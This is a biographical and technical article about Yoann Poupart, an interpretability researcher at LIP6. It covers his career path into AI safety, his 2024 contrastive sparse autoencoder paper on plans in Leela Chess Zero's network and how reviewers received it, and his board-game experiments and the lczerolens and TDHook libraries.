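# Yoann Poupart: career, research and views on AI safety

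## Education, entry into AI safety and career to 2026

Yoann Poupart is a French doctoral student in artificial intelligence (AI) at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Sorbonne University in Paris. Poupart works on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. Most of this research concerns networks that play board games or that cooperate or compete with other networks in a shared environment. Poupart's best-known work is a 2024 paper on the network inside a chess engine.

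A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure gradually tunes to improve the outputs. Given an input such as a chess position, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a move. Anyone who has the network can print out its activations, but they are not labelled. Interpretability research is largely the attempt to work out which patterns of activations represent something, such as a threatened queen, and whether those patterns affect the move.

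In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, without showing it the right action in advance. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes multi-agent reinforcement learning as a loop. At each step, every agent receives an observation, perhaps with messages from the others, and produces an action. During training, an algorithm also sends each agent a correction that adjusts its network. Nobody writes down the strategy the agents learn, so anyone who wants to know why an agent acted as it did has to work it out from the network afterwards.

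Most of the record of Poupart's career comes from Poupart, in a CV of May 2024, a personal website and a few online profiles. Published papers and the laboratory's pages confirm the outline, but the training courses, industry jobs and start-up rest mainly on Poupart's word. On the website's home page, Poupart promises an autobiographical story called "A Convoluted Study Path", a title that fits the years before the doctorate.

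### From physics to machine learning

Poupart's earliest publication is a physics paper, *Topology-driven ordering of flocking matter* (Chardac, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021). It lists Poupart third of five authors, affiliated with the physics laboratory of ENS de Lyon, one of France's selective *écoles normales supérieures*, which train researchers and teachers. The team studied microscopic plastic beads that roll under an electric field and start to move as a flock when crowded together. At first the flow is full of defects (vortices and their opposites), around which the directions of motion do not fit together. The team found that a shifting network of walls (lines across which the direction of motion changes abruptly) links these defects and guides them towards one another until they cancel and the beads flow in an orderly way.

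The paper, published in *Physical Review X* in 2021, is the only publication on Poupart's 2024 CV. It is also the main evidence of a physics background, since the CV lists no physics degree. The degree on the CV is a master's in complex systems (the study of how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts), completed at ENS de Lyon in August 2022.

From February to July of that year, Poupart was a trainee researcher with iCSS, the University of Kent's cyber security institute, working between Lyon and Canterbury. The project aimed to measure how much private information leaks through Google Street View, and Poupart used models that detect faces and licence plates. Google blurs both before publishing the images, so these models can, in principle, find any that the blurring missed. The CV has no figures for how many were missed.

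In *About me*, Poupart calls 2022–23 a gap year and mentions teaching introductory computer science in high school during it. Poupart had earlier spent longer as a private tutor, teaching mathematics for about six years and computer science for about three. Poupart thought classroom teaching reached more pupils than tutoring but had less impact.

For much of the gap year, from January to September 2023, Poupart worked as a machine-learning engineer in Lyon at Esker, which sells software for automating business paperwork. The work was on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and included semantic search (retrieving documents by meaning rather than by matching words) and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower task). In *Creating a Startup*, Poupart (2023) credits an apprenticeship with practical experience of training models and deploying them in the cloud.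 Poupart does not name the employer there, but it was probably Esker. The CV supports this, as its Esker entry mentions a public code repository for "the courses part".

### Training in AI safety

In October 2022, between the master's and the job at Esker, Poupart attended ML for Good, a bootcamp in Lyon. This was Poupart's first dated contact with AI safety. According to Poupart, the bootcamp covered the main issues of AI safety, advanced deep-learning models and applied research projects.

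EffiSciences, a French non-profit started in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards the century's most pressing problems, organised the bootcamp. In *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, the group reported that it had about twenty volunteers and four employees and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. It held several of these bootcamps within a year, and Poupart attended one of the early ones, no more than ten months after the group began.

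Poupart did more training between January and August 2023, mostly while working at Esker. The CV lists the courses on one line as AGISF 101, ARENA and then AGISF 201. AGISF stands for AGI Safety Fundamentals, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. AGISF is usually a reading course in which participants discuss weekly texts in small groups. The texts cover why advanced systems might pursue goals that their designers did not intend and what researchers propose to do about it. The 201 course takes people who know that material further into the research literature.

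ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is much more practical. Participants build a transformer (the type of network behind language models), examine its internal workings and train agents by reinforcement learning. Poupart's later research combines the last two subjects. It is not clear how Poupart took the course. ARENA teaches in London and also puts its exercises online, and Poupart gives the location for this group of activities as "Paris & Remote", which would fit working through the online material.

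The same CV entry lists an AI safety hackathon on machine unlearning at Meta. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's photographs, from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Poupart also lists the machine-unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but gives no result for it.

The courses led to a supervised project in September 2023, when Poupart joined SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches people new to the field with more experienced mentors for part-time research. Chan Bae, whose address on the CV is at the University of California, Berkeley, supervised Poupart's work on the failure modes of predictive agents. A network that has only learned to predict can still serve as an agent if someone asks it what a competent actor would do next and then carries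 out the answer. But a good prediction of somebody else's behaviour is not always a good action for the system that makes it. For instance, a chess program that imitates a grandmaster's opening sacrifice may be unable to play the follow-up that made the sacrifice sound.

Poupart summarises the method as training for goal-directedness together with a "Bayesian formulation", which treats the network's beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. The CV lists a workshop presentation as the outcome and shows the project still running in May 2024. SPAR is the first entry in this group that lists safety research with a named supervisor.

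### A start-up and a stay in Berlin

In June 2023, Poupart and two partners founded Blockloads, which makes tools for people who run online shops on Shopify. Poupart became chief technology officer, responsible for the server software and for building AI into the products. One partner, who has a master's in marketing and management, became chief executive, and the other, an engineer trained in logistics, took charge of operations and finance.

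Changing the layout of a Shopify site is awkward for people who do not program, so Blockloads was meant to offer ready-made sections that a shopkeeper could drop into place. Poupart joined after talks with the other two founders in January 2023, mainly for the chance to integrate AI, and later admitted to having perhaps been naive about the work this would take. Much of the effort went into making the software stable and easy to deploy. Poupart also considers it a mistake that the founders discussed how to divide the shares before they had tried working together, at a time when Poupart had other career plans and a full schedule.

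At the end of 2023 the founders planned to launch their first products within the following year, at lower prices than established competitors, with AI applications ready by the summer. Poupart's CV of May 2024 instead emphasizes "customer-driven development of tailored solutions", which sounds more like custom work than a product on general sale. It also mentions plans to hire interns soon and still lists the role as current.

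Blockloads's published aims concern cheaper and easier websites for small shopkeepers, not AI safety. Poupart nevertheless saw business as one of two routes into the field. In the summary of a November 2023 essay in *Stories*, Poupart commits to pursuing interpretability "through research and entrepreneurship".

In October 2023 Poupart became a visiting researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, supervised by Ekkehard Schnoor. The institute is part of Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes, and Poupart's CV links to its explainable AI group. Poupart studied the mechanistic interpretability of planning in reinforcement-learning models, which means tracing the internal steps by which a network weighs sequences of future actions before choosing one.

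The CV entry mentions variations on the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from past situations and actions and a target total reward. This network is similar to the predictive agents in the SPAR project, which Poupart was working on in the same months. The entry also names a research competition run by Chessable, an online chess-training company. In January and February 2024, during the stay, Poupart also posted two board-game experiments on the website.

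In June 2024, Poupart released *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024). The paper addresses how to find plans inside a network, which was also the question of the Berlin visit, but it lists only ENS de Lyon as an affiliation. The reason is probably administrative, since Poupart's CV from May 2024 shows a "long research project" at the school still in progress, nearly two years after the master's.

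### Doctorate at LIP6

Poupart's link with LIP6 began before the doctorate. While still at ENS de Lyon, Poupart wrote the research proposal *Interpretability for Multi-Agent Systems Safety* with Nicolas Maudet, a full professor at LIP6 who became a supervisor of the thesis. The second supervisor, Aurélie Beynier, is also a full professor and heads the laboratory's group on multi-agent systems, in which several agents act in the same environment. Beynier's *Research Activities* dates the start of the thesis to October 2024 and gives its title as *Interprétabilité pour les systèmes multi-agents profonds* (interpretability for deep multi-agent systems, where "deep" refers to networks of many layers).

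The supervisors work on multi-agent systems. LIP6's *Group Members* lists Beynier's research as collective decision-making and multi-agent planning and learning, and Maudet's as formal argumentation and computational social choice, which uses computer science to study procedures such as voting. Interpretability appears on that page only in Poupart's entry. Poupart therefore brought the interpretability methods from the earlier work on chess and from Berlin, while the group provides expertise on how agents interact. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor in the group, lists AI safety as a research interest.

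Two papers from 2025 list Poupart's new affiliation. In the first, from February, he and both his supervisors argue for explaining trained multi-agent systems directly, without redesigning them. The second, *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), is a single-author paper from September that presents a software library for interpretability. His post also includes some teaching, which he planned to begin with practical exercises in basic Python at Sorbonne University.

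As of November 2026, LIP6 still lists Poupart as a PhD student with the same thesis topic. Poupart's GitHub profile is out of date and still gives ENS de Lyon as the current place of study. An older home page at that school lists Poupart as a "trainee researcher". Both that page and the newer home page give AI safety as Poupart's focus.

In the version of the About page online in April 2026, Poupart hopes to become a full-time entrepreneur in September 2027, and so does not seem to be heading for an academic post. That date is almost exactly three years after the thesis began, the standard length of a French doctorate. The page does not mention Blockloads or name another company. It lists only broad themes under entrepreneurship, including "Safely Democratising AI" and "Trusted AI".

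As of June 2026, Poupart belonged to the Entrepreneur First group on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Entrepreneur First invests in people before they have a company, so the membership is a small hint of how Poupart might get there. It may mean little, because Entrepreneur First also co-organised a hackathon on privacy-preserving AI, and Poupart had joined the hackathon's group.

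## The 2024 paper on plans in a chess engine's network

In the 2024 chess paper, Poupart looks for concepts that the engine's network represents on a good line of play but not on a worse one. Most earlier interpretability work examined one position at a time, and Poupart argues that this cannot explain reasoning over several moves.

Two workshops accepted the paper in 2024, although listings differ on the venue. Poupart's project page lists a workshop on interpretable policies at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC). The bibliography ML Anthology lists the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The ICML acceptance is well supported, since Poupart's poster also carries that workshop's name. The RLC acceptance is known only from Poupart, but the dates are consistent with it. The comment on Poupart's preprint of 6 June 2024 mentions the RLC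 workshop, whose organisers were due to send out decisions a week earlier.

A paper could appear at both workshops. InterpPol, the RLC workshop, planned no proceedings and welcomed work submitted elsewhere, according to its *Call for Papers* (2024). The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) allowed papers from other workshops without proceedings. It accepted 93 papers.

### How Leela Chess Zero chooses a move

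The engine in the paper is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the engine runs the tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves before choosing a move, and loads the neural network from a separate file. Researchers can therefore study the network with or without the search.

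The network receives the current position and the seven before it as a stack of 112 8×8 grids. For instance, one grid marks the player's own pawns. The network computes a probability for each of 1,858 possible moves (the policy), the chances of a win, draw or loss, and an estimate of how many moves remain.

The search starts from the current position, called the root, and builds a tree of continuations. At each position s in the tree it follows the move a with the highest score:

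U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the search's current estimate of the move's value, P is the move's probability under the policy, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is over all legal moves b, and the constant k sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for a move that has a high policy probability but has rarely been tried, and it shrinks each time the move is tried. The search begins with the moves the network rates highly and turns to others if the results are poor.

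The network trains by playing against a copy of itself and learning to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The trained network's output therefore reflects some of what earlier searches found, even when it runs without a search.

### Comparing better and worse lines

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, which could be predicted accurately from its activations. Such studies use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to test what information those activations contain. These probes need labelled examples, so they can only find concepts that somebody has already named.

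Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, replaced the human labels with comparisons from the search. For a given position they took the line AlphaZero chose and some worse lines from the same search tree. A line counted as worse if the search gave it a lower value or visited it less often. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

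where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t on the chosen line and the worse one. Among the vectors that meet this condition, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. The result is a direction in the activations along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as the alternative. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

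Many of these vectors applied to only one position, so the team kept only concepts that it could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This removed 97.6% of the concepts, and a test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version by Schut and colleagues (2025), reports that the four together solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first, and 24 of 51 new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The team calls this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves.

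### The contrastive sparse autoencoder

Schut and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each concept. Poupart wanted to learn many concepts at once, and used a sparse autoencoder to do it. This is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here h is the original set of activations, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the reconstruction from those features. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

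Training can bypass the second term by shrinking the features and lengthening the dictionary entries to compensate. Poupart prevented this by multiplying each feature's strength by the length of its entry.

Poupart's variant, the contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE), works on pairs. Poupart starts from a root position and takes two later positions at equal depth, one on a better line and one on a worse line. The chess network computes activations for all three positions, and Poupart joins the root's activations to those of the better position and, separately, to those of the worse one.

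The autoencoder turns each of these two inputs into features, in two groups that Poupart fixed in advance. The c-features should hold what the two lines have in common, and the d-features what differs. An extra loss enforces the split:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term is zero when the c-features are identical on both lines. The second term is zero when no d-feature is active on both lines.

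Suppose, with invented numbers, c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (2, 0.5), d⁺ = (3, 0) and d⁻ = (1, 2). The c-features contribute |2 − 2| + |1 − 0.5| = 0.5 and the d-features contribute |3 × 1| + |0 × 2| = 3, for a total of 3.5. The first d-feature accounts for 3 of this because it is active on both lines. If training switched it off on the worse line, so that d⁻ = (0, 2), the total would fall to 0.5.

This loss stays the same if the better and worse lines trade places. It can therefore separate out anything that differs between two positions, such as a pawn that has moved, whether or not it makes one line better. Information about quality enters only through a further loss, from a linear probe that tries to tell the two lines apart by their d-features:

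−log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻))

P is the probability the probe assigns to its input coming from the better line. The loss is small when P is near 1 for the better line and near 0 for the worse one. Poupart also trained the c-features to reconstruct the root position by themselves, since both lines share it.

### What "optimal" means in the data

Poupart started with about 20,000 games from the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess engines. Poupart says these produced 20 million positions, which would be a thousand per game, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. After excluding the openings, Poupart drew 200,000 random positions for training and 20,000 for testing, and sampled lines of play from each.

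To choose the moves of the "optimal" lines, Poupart used this score:

U(s,a) = αV + βM + γP

V is the network's evaluation of the position after the move, M is an adjustment for how long the game is likely to last, and P is the policy's probability. Unlike the engine's own formula, this one has no visit counts. It uses only the network's raw outputs, so the lines were chosen without tree search.

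Poupart set the weights by playing matches against the policy alone, using four versions of the network. The best rule weighted V and P equally and ignored M. It scored −0.05 on average, slightly worse than the policy alone, and −0.13 and −0.15 with the two strongest networks. The other reported rules averaged between −0.36 and −0.55. The "optimal" lines are therefore moves that the network rates highly on first evaluation, and the tests provide no evidence that they are better than the policy's own choices.

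This gives Poupart a weaker basis for talking about plans than Schut and colleagues had. They defined a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions and took their preferred lines from the search. In Poupart's data, each move is the best-scoring one in its own position. The moves may still form a plan, because the network learned from past searches, but Poupart did not test this.

The worse lines are also a problem, because Poupart sampled them from the moves other than the best one, and the second-best move in chess is often nearly as good. Schut and colleagues discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. Poupart describes no such filter, so some of his "optimal" and "suboptimal" labels are probably close to random.

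The method is also limited because the activations for a later position come from giving that position to the network. A d-feature can therefore show how the network represents the position once it is on the board, but not that the network anticipated it at the root.

### What the features captured

The trained CSAE has a dictionary of 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at once. They account for 81% of the variation in the 256 activations they reconstruct (R² = 0.81). To check the split between c- and d-features, Poupart trained a linear probe on each group to tell better lines from worse ones, and tested both probes on new positions.

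| Features | Active in under 0.1% of samples | Active in over 10% of samples | Probe precision | Probe recall | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (common) | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| d (differentiating) | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Precision is the share of lines the probe labels "better" that really are better, recall is the share of better lines it labels correctly, and F1 combines the two. If better and worse lines are equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5, and the three probes are right about 54%, 57% and 58% of the time.

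Poupart writes that the probe performs better with the c-features, but in the paper's results it performs better with the d-features. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the results fit the design. With a perfect split, the c-features would be the same on both lines, and a probe on them could do no better than chance. However, the d-features lead by only about three correct answers in 100, and Poupart gives no margin of error.

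The d-features may still be useful despite the low scores, because arbitrary labels would hold back any classifier. The autoencoder also appears to process the board one square at a time, and many squares look much the same on both lines. A probe trained on the original activations would have shown how much information they contained, but Poupart does not report one.

Poupart's main evidence comes from examining individual features, by retrieving the board squares where each was most active and looking for a common theme. One feature seems to concern protection. In one example, it is active on the king, on a traditional safe square for the king and on the path between them. In another, the black king is in danger and bringing back the queen might help. A second feature seems to represent rook threats. In one position a black rook should give check, and in another a white rook should take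 a knight.

Poupart describes these examples as cherry-picked. They all come from the 16 samples that activated each feature most, so they don't show how often the feature is active when no rook threatens anything, or inactive when one does.

Other features clearly do not represent plans. One mostly tracks a single corner square, a1. Another is active on almost every square in one line and inactive in the other example Poupart shows, so it works like an entry in a lookup table. Poupart found that the c-features in particular had memorised certain lines. Colour is also a problem because the network's input flips the board when Black is to move, so a feature can mean something different for each side.

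Inspecting 2,048 features by hand is slow, so Poupart also grouped them automatically into a tree based on when they are active. Many features did not fit any group, and Poupart did not label the groups.

### The reviews and Poupart's response

Poupart published a summary of the ICML reviewers' criticisms on the project page, with a plan for answering them. The summary is the only known source for the reviews, and in it Poupart is frank about how critical they were.

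| Criticism | Poupart's plan | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few details of the training, the data and the layers used | None listed | No revised preprint |
| No comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders or other methods | Compare with ordinary sparse autoencoders, simple heuristic models and other techniques | A comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders on the poster |
| A few cherry-picked features, with no wider check of their meaning | Analyse more features in detail | The poster shows the rook-threat feature again |
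| Clustering that does not help to explain the features | Rethink it or drop it | The poster leaves it out |
| Probe scores barely above chance, and no demonstrated effect on the engine's play | Remove features one at a time and measure the effect | An experiment of this kind on the poster |

The most important addition is the ablation study in the last row. Poupart first recorded the network's perplexity on chess puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site. Perplexity normally measures how little probability a model gives to the right answer. Poupart then replaced the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, removed one feature at a time, and measured the change in both perplexity and reconstruction quality.

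Removing CSAE features affected performance more than removing ordinary sparse-autoencoder features did, but affected the reconstruction less. This is the best evidence that the contrastive training picks out features that matter for the engine's moves, which the June paper had not shown. But the poster plots the result without giving numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Poupart calls the effect on performance "planning impact", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Many puzzles depend on a short tactic, and a feature that only detects an attacked queen could greatly affect performance on them without being part of any plan. The poster lists "shallow feature interpretation" and "shallow feature relevance analysis" among the limitations.

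The poster does not include the comparison with simple heuristic models, and Poupart had already left a proper benchmark to future research. The preprint's record lists only the original version. Others can still run the missing tests because Poupart released the code and data, and the trained autoencoders are in lczero-planning's *saes* repository on Hugging Face.

### Later doubts about sparse autoencoders

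Another paper at the ICML workshop, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), offered one way to build such a benchmark. It used language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. Board games have many features that anyone can verify, such as a knight on f3, so researchers can measure how well a sparse autoencoder recovers them. The same approach would suit Poupart's rook-threat feature, since a short program can work out which pieces a rook attacks in any position.

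*CE-Bench* (2025), a later test for language models, uses pairs of contrasting stories to score how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's features are, without using another language model as a judge. Its results have a rank correlation of over 0.7 with those of SAEBench, an existing benchmark, so the two broadly agree on which autoencoders are better. However, a high score on either does not guarantee that the network uses those features.

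Other researchers question whether the standard training method finds the right features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Mila's Shruti Joshi and colleagues consider networks that represent more concepts than they have activations. In controlled experiments, apparently from the same study, they found that the learned dictionary entries "point in substantially wrong directions". A better procedure for choosing which entries to activate did not make up for this. The problem was solvable with a good dictionary at every scale they tested, so the fault lay in how the autoencoders learned their dictionaries.

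Harvard CRISP's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence* project makes the related criticism that the geometric assumptions built into sparse autoencoders limit what they can extract, and often exclude concepts that form hierarchies. Chess plans may well form hierarchies, since a plan to attack the king can contain a smaller plan to open a file.

These findings do not come from Leela's network, but the CSAE learns its dictionary in much the same way, with eight times as many entries as activations. The contrastive loss affects which features are active on which line, but it does not obviously prevent the dictionary from reconstructing the activations fairly well from the wrong features.

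## Board-game experiments and the TDHook software library

Around the time of the chess paper, Poupart posted two smaller game experiments and began writing software for interpreting Leela's networks. A more general library, TDHook, followed in 2025.

### Tracing a move back through an Othello network

In January 2024, on the personal website yp-edu, Poupart demonstrated layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on an AlphaZero-style network trained to play Othello. LRP is an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Poupart was visiting the Fraunhofer institute in Berlin at the time. Its researchers introduced LRP in 2015 with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

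LRP runs the network as usual and then sends the output backwards, one layer at a time. In the simplest version, unit j in one layer receives the relevance

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) · R_k

Here a_j is the unit's activation, w_jk is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance already assigned to unit k. The rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

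Suppose a move scores 6, with one unit contributing 4 and another 2. If three quarters of the first unit's input came from a disc in the corner and one quarter from the disc beside it, those discs receive 3 and 1. The second unit passes back its 2 in the same way. The result is a map of the board whose scores add up to 6.

On the website's *Tagged #XAI* page, Poupart presents the article as an illustration of the method and mentions no discovery about Othello. The article was still useful preparation, since LRP reappears in both of Poupart's software libraries.

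### GPT-2 as a chess player

The second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. DeepMind had just trained a transformer on evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish and shown that it could play chess at grandmaster level without search. In *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* (2024), Poupart tried a version that needed much less compute, skipping the evaluations and training GPT-2 to predict the next move in games Stockfish had played against itself.

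The model receives a single position as a line of text and outputs a move. Training took one pass through the data and 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Poupart needed a day to set up the project and about three more to release everything. The *Model Card for gpt2-stockfish-debug* reports a loss (prediction error) of 0.138 on the evaluation data, which is a weak indicator of playing strength. Poupart says the model plays "decently" but reports no rating or match results.

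Some of the difficulty comes from the text format. GPT-2 splits text into chunks called tokens, and it can treat the letters for a neighbouring knight and bishop as one token. The notation also writes eight empty squares as the digit 8, so the model has to infer the board's geometry. Poupart suggested giving each square its own token, as Leela's newer networks do.

Poupart also found an easy way to beat the model. About 13,000 of the 262,000 training games open with White's king's pawn moving one square, but none continues with the early queen move that Poupart likes to play next. Against that move, the model pushed an irrelevant pawn, then developed a knight and allowed checkmate on move four. Poupart thinks the model played moves that are common in general because it had not seen the position in training. That explanation can't be complete, because most middlegame positions are also new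 to the model.

Poupart built a viewer that projects the model's attention weights onto a chessboard. Attention is how a transformer moves information between parts of its input, and each attention head assigns weights that determine how much one token draws from each of the others. One early head focused on knights, but only where a knight shared a token with another piece. Before the first blunder, most heads in the last layer attended strongly to a pawn that the model then did not move. Poupart used this case to warn that attention weights show where information comes from but not what the network does with it.

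### Tools for Leela's networks

Poupart dates the first version of lczerolens to 9 February 2024, a few weeks before the GPT-2 post. The library loads Leela's networks into PyTorch, the standard Python toolkit for neural networks, and converts between chess positions, the network's input grids and its numbered moves. Users can apply any interpretability library they prefer. In the *Visualise Heatmaps* guide, for instance, Poupart extracts one attention head's weights and draws them on a board.

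The library's *Tutorials* cover learned look-ahead, training sparse autoencoders, and using LRP to estimate the network's value for each piece. Its *lczerolens* page on Hugging Face also has 3.97 million Lichess puzzles and about 23,300 engine-championship games.

Few people other than Poupart seem to use lczerolens. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 15 stars, 406 downloads in a month and no packages that depend on it. Poupart had opened all 33 issues and 62 of the 65 proposed code changes.

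### Learned look-ahead

The look-ahead tutorial takes its name from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), in which Jenner, Kapur and colleagues gave Leela's network only the starting position and looked inside it for traces of future moves. Poupart's chess paper could not show whether the network had anticipated later positions, because his contrastive method gave it those positions.

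They used a 15-layer transformer version of Leela, which keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, choosing those that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

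Their main technique was activation patching. They changed a small detail of the position so that the correct move no longer worked, ran the network on the altered position, and copied its activations on one square into a run on the original. If the network's choice changed a lot, that square held information the choice depended on. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

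One attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, the team trained a simple probe to read the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that had one clear best line and that the network had already solved, so it does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

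In December 2024 Poupart posted a draft about the study *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024). Poupart accepted that the network encodes and uses future lines of play, but called the details of the mechanism "still fuzzy". In particular, it was unclear whether the network considered one line or compared several. Poupart also approved of the random-network control, because a probe that is too powerful can learn patterns in the data that the network does not represent.

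Poupart also argues in the draft that Leela is a good research subject. The Leela team has released networks of many designs and sizes, and snapshots from different stages of training. Poupart called them a "drosophila" for interpretability, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and comes in many variants. Researchers could use these networks to check whether look-ahead appears suddenly or gradually during training, and whether small networks have it at all. Poupart proposed a comparison of this kind, but the draft's sections on reproducing the results and analysing other models are empty.

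Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later examined whether a network considers several lines of play, using 609 puzzles with alternative solutions. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it represents both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the network, although the probe was much less accurate for the seventh. The results depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other three-move puzzles.

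*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. A researcher who finds a plan inside a network therefore can't assume that the network will follow it, which is also a problem for Poupart's search for plans.

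### What TDHook is for

Poupart released TDHook in August 2025 and described it in a paper the following month. The library is for networks that do not fit the usual pattern of one input and one output. Leela's network, for example, outputs both move probabilities and an evaluation. A reinforcement-learning agent often consists of two separate networks, a policy that chooses actions and a value network that estimates future reward. In a multi-agent system, each agent may have its own pair.

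Poupart notes that captum, the most widely used PyTorch interpretability library, has a large collection of attribution methods but no general way to change activations. The nnsight library can change them but has no ready-made methods. TDHook provides a general way to change activations and more than 25 ready-made methods for attribution, working with activations, and analysing or editing a network's weights.

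TDHook relies on two existing pieces of software, PyTorch's hooks and TensorDict. Hooks are functions that run whenever data passes through a chosen layer. They can copy the layer's activations or replace them before the next layer receives them, so the researcher doesn't have to rewrite the network. TensorDict stores arrays of numbers under names, so an agent's observations, activations and attributions can all sit in one container, and the output of one method can become the input of the next.

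### Attribution and intervention step by step

TDHook's attribution methods include integrated gradients. The gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. It can mislead when the output has levelled off, because a small change then has no effect even if the input mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline b to the real input x:

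A_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, A_i is the score for input i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For F = x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the gradient is 6 at the input but averages 3 along the path. The attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the change in the output.

In the example that accompanies TDHook 0.3.0, Poupart uses a small network with four inputs and two outputs. The user stores the four inputs and a baseline of zeros in a TensorDict, and writes a short function that selects the first output as the one to explain. TDHook then wraps the network, computes the gradients and returns four scores, one per input. It removes its hooks when the block of code ends.

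An intervention changes the network's computation partway through. To repeat the patching experiment on Leela, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the altered position and save the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Open a second run on the original position and specify which of that layer's activations to replace with the saved ones. TDHook registers the hooks, but the network has not run yet.
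3. Ask for any later activations of interest. TDHook returns placeholders, since the values do not exist yet.
4. Close the run. The network now computes its output, the hooks make the replacement, and the placeholders fill with real values.

Repeating this for every layer and square takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference in activations by the gradient of the output, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Poupart used TDHook to compare versions of this method on GPT-2, including a recent one that replaces the gradient with LRP scores. Only methods closely related to the gradient agreed well with actual patching, and the LRP version's results depended heavily on the propagation rule.

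### The reinforcement-learning examples

Poupart's first example agent is Maia-1900, a chess network in Leela's format that imitates human players. In the chosen position, Black can force checkmate in two moves with a rook that a bishop protects. Poupart computed gradients separately for the best move and for the probability of winning. For the move, the rook and bishop scored positively and White's king negatively. For the win probability, White's queen also scored highly, probably because a black knight could capture it.

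These maps make sense in chess terms, but Poupart already knew the solution when interpreting them, and one position isn't enough to tell how often such maps are misleading. Poupart says their predictive power is limited.

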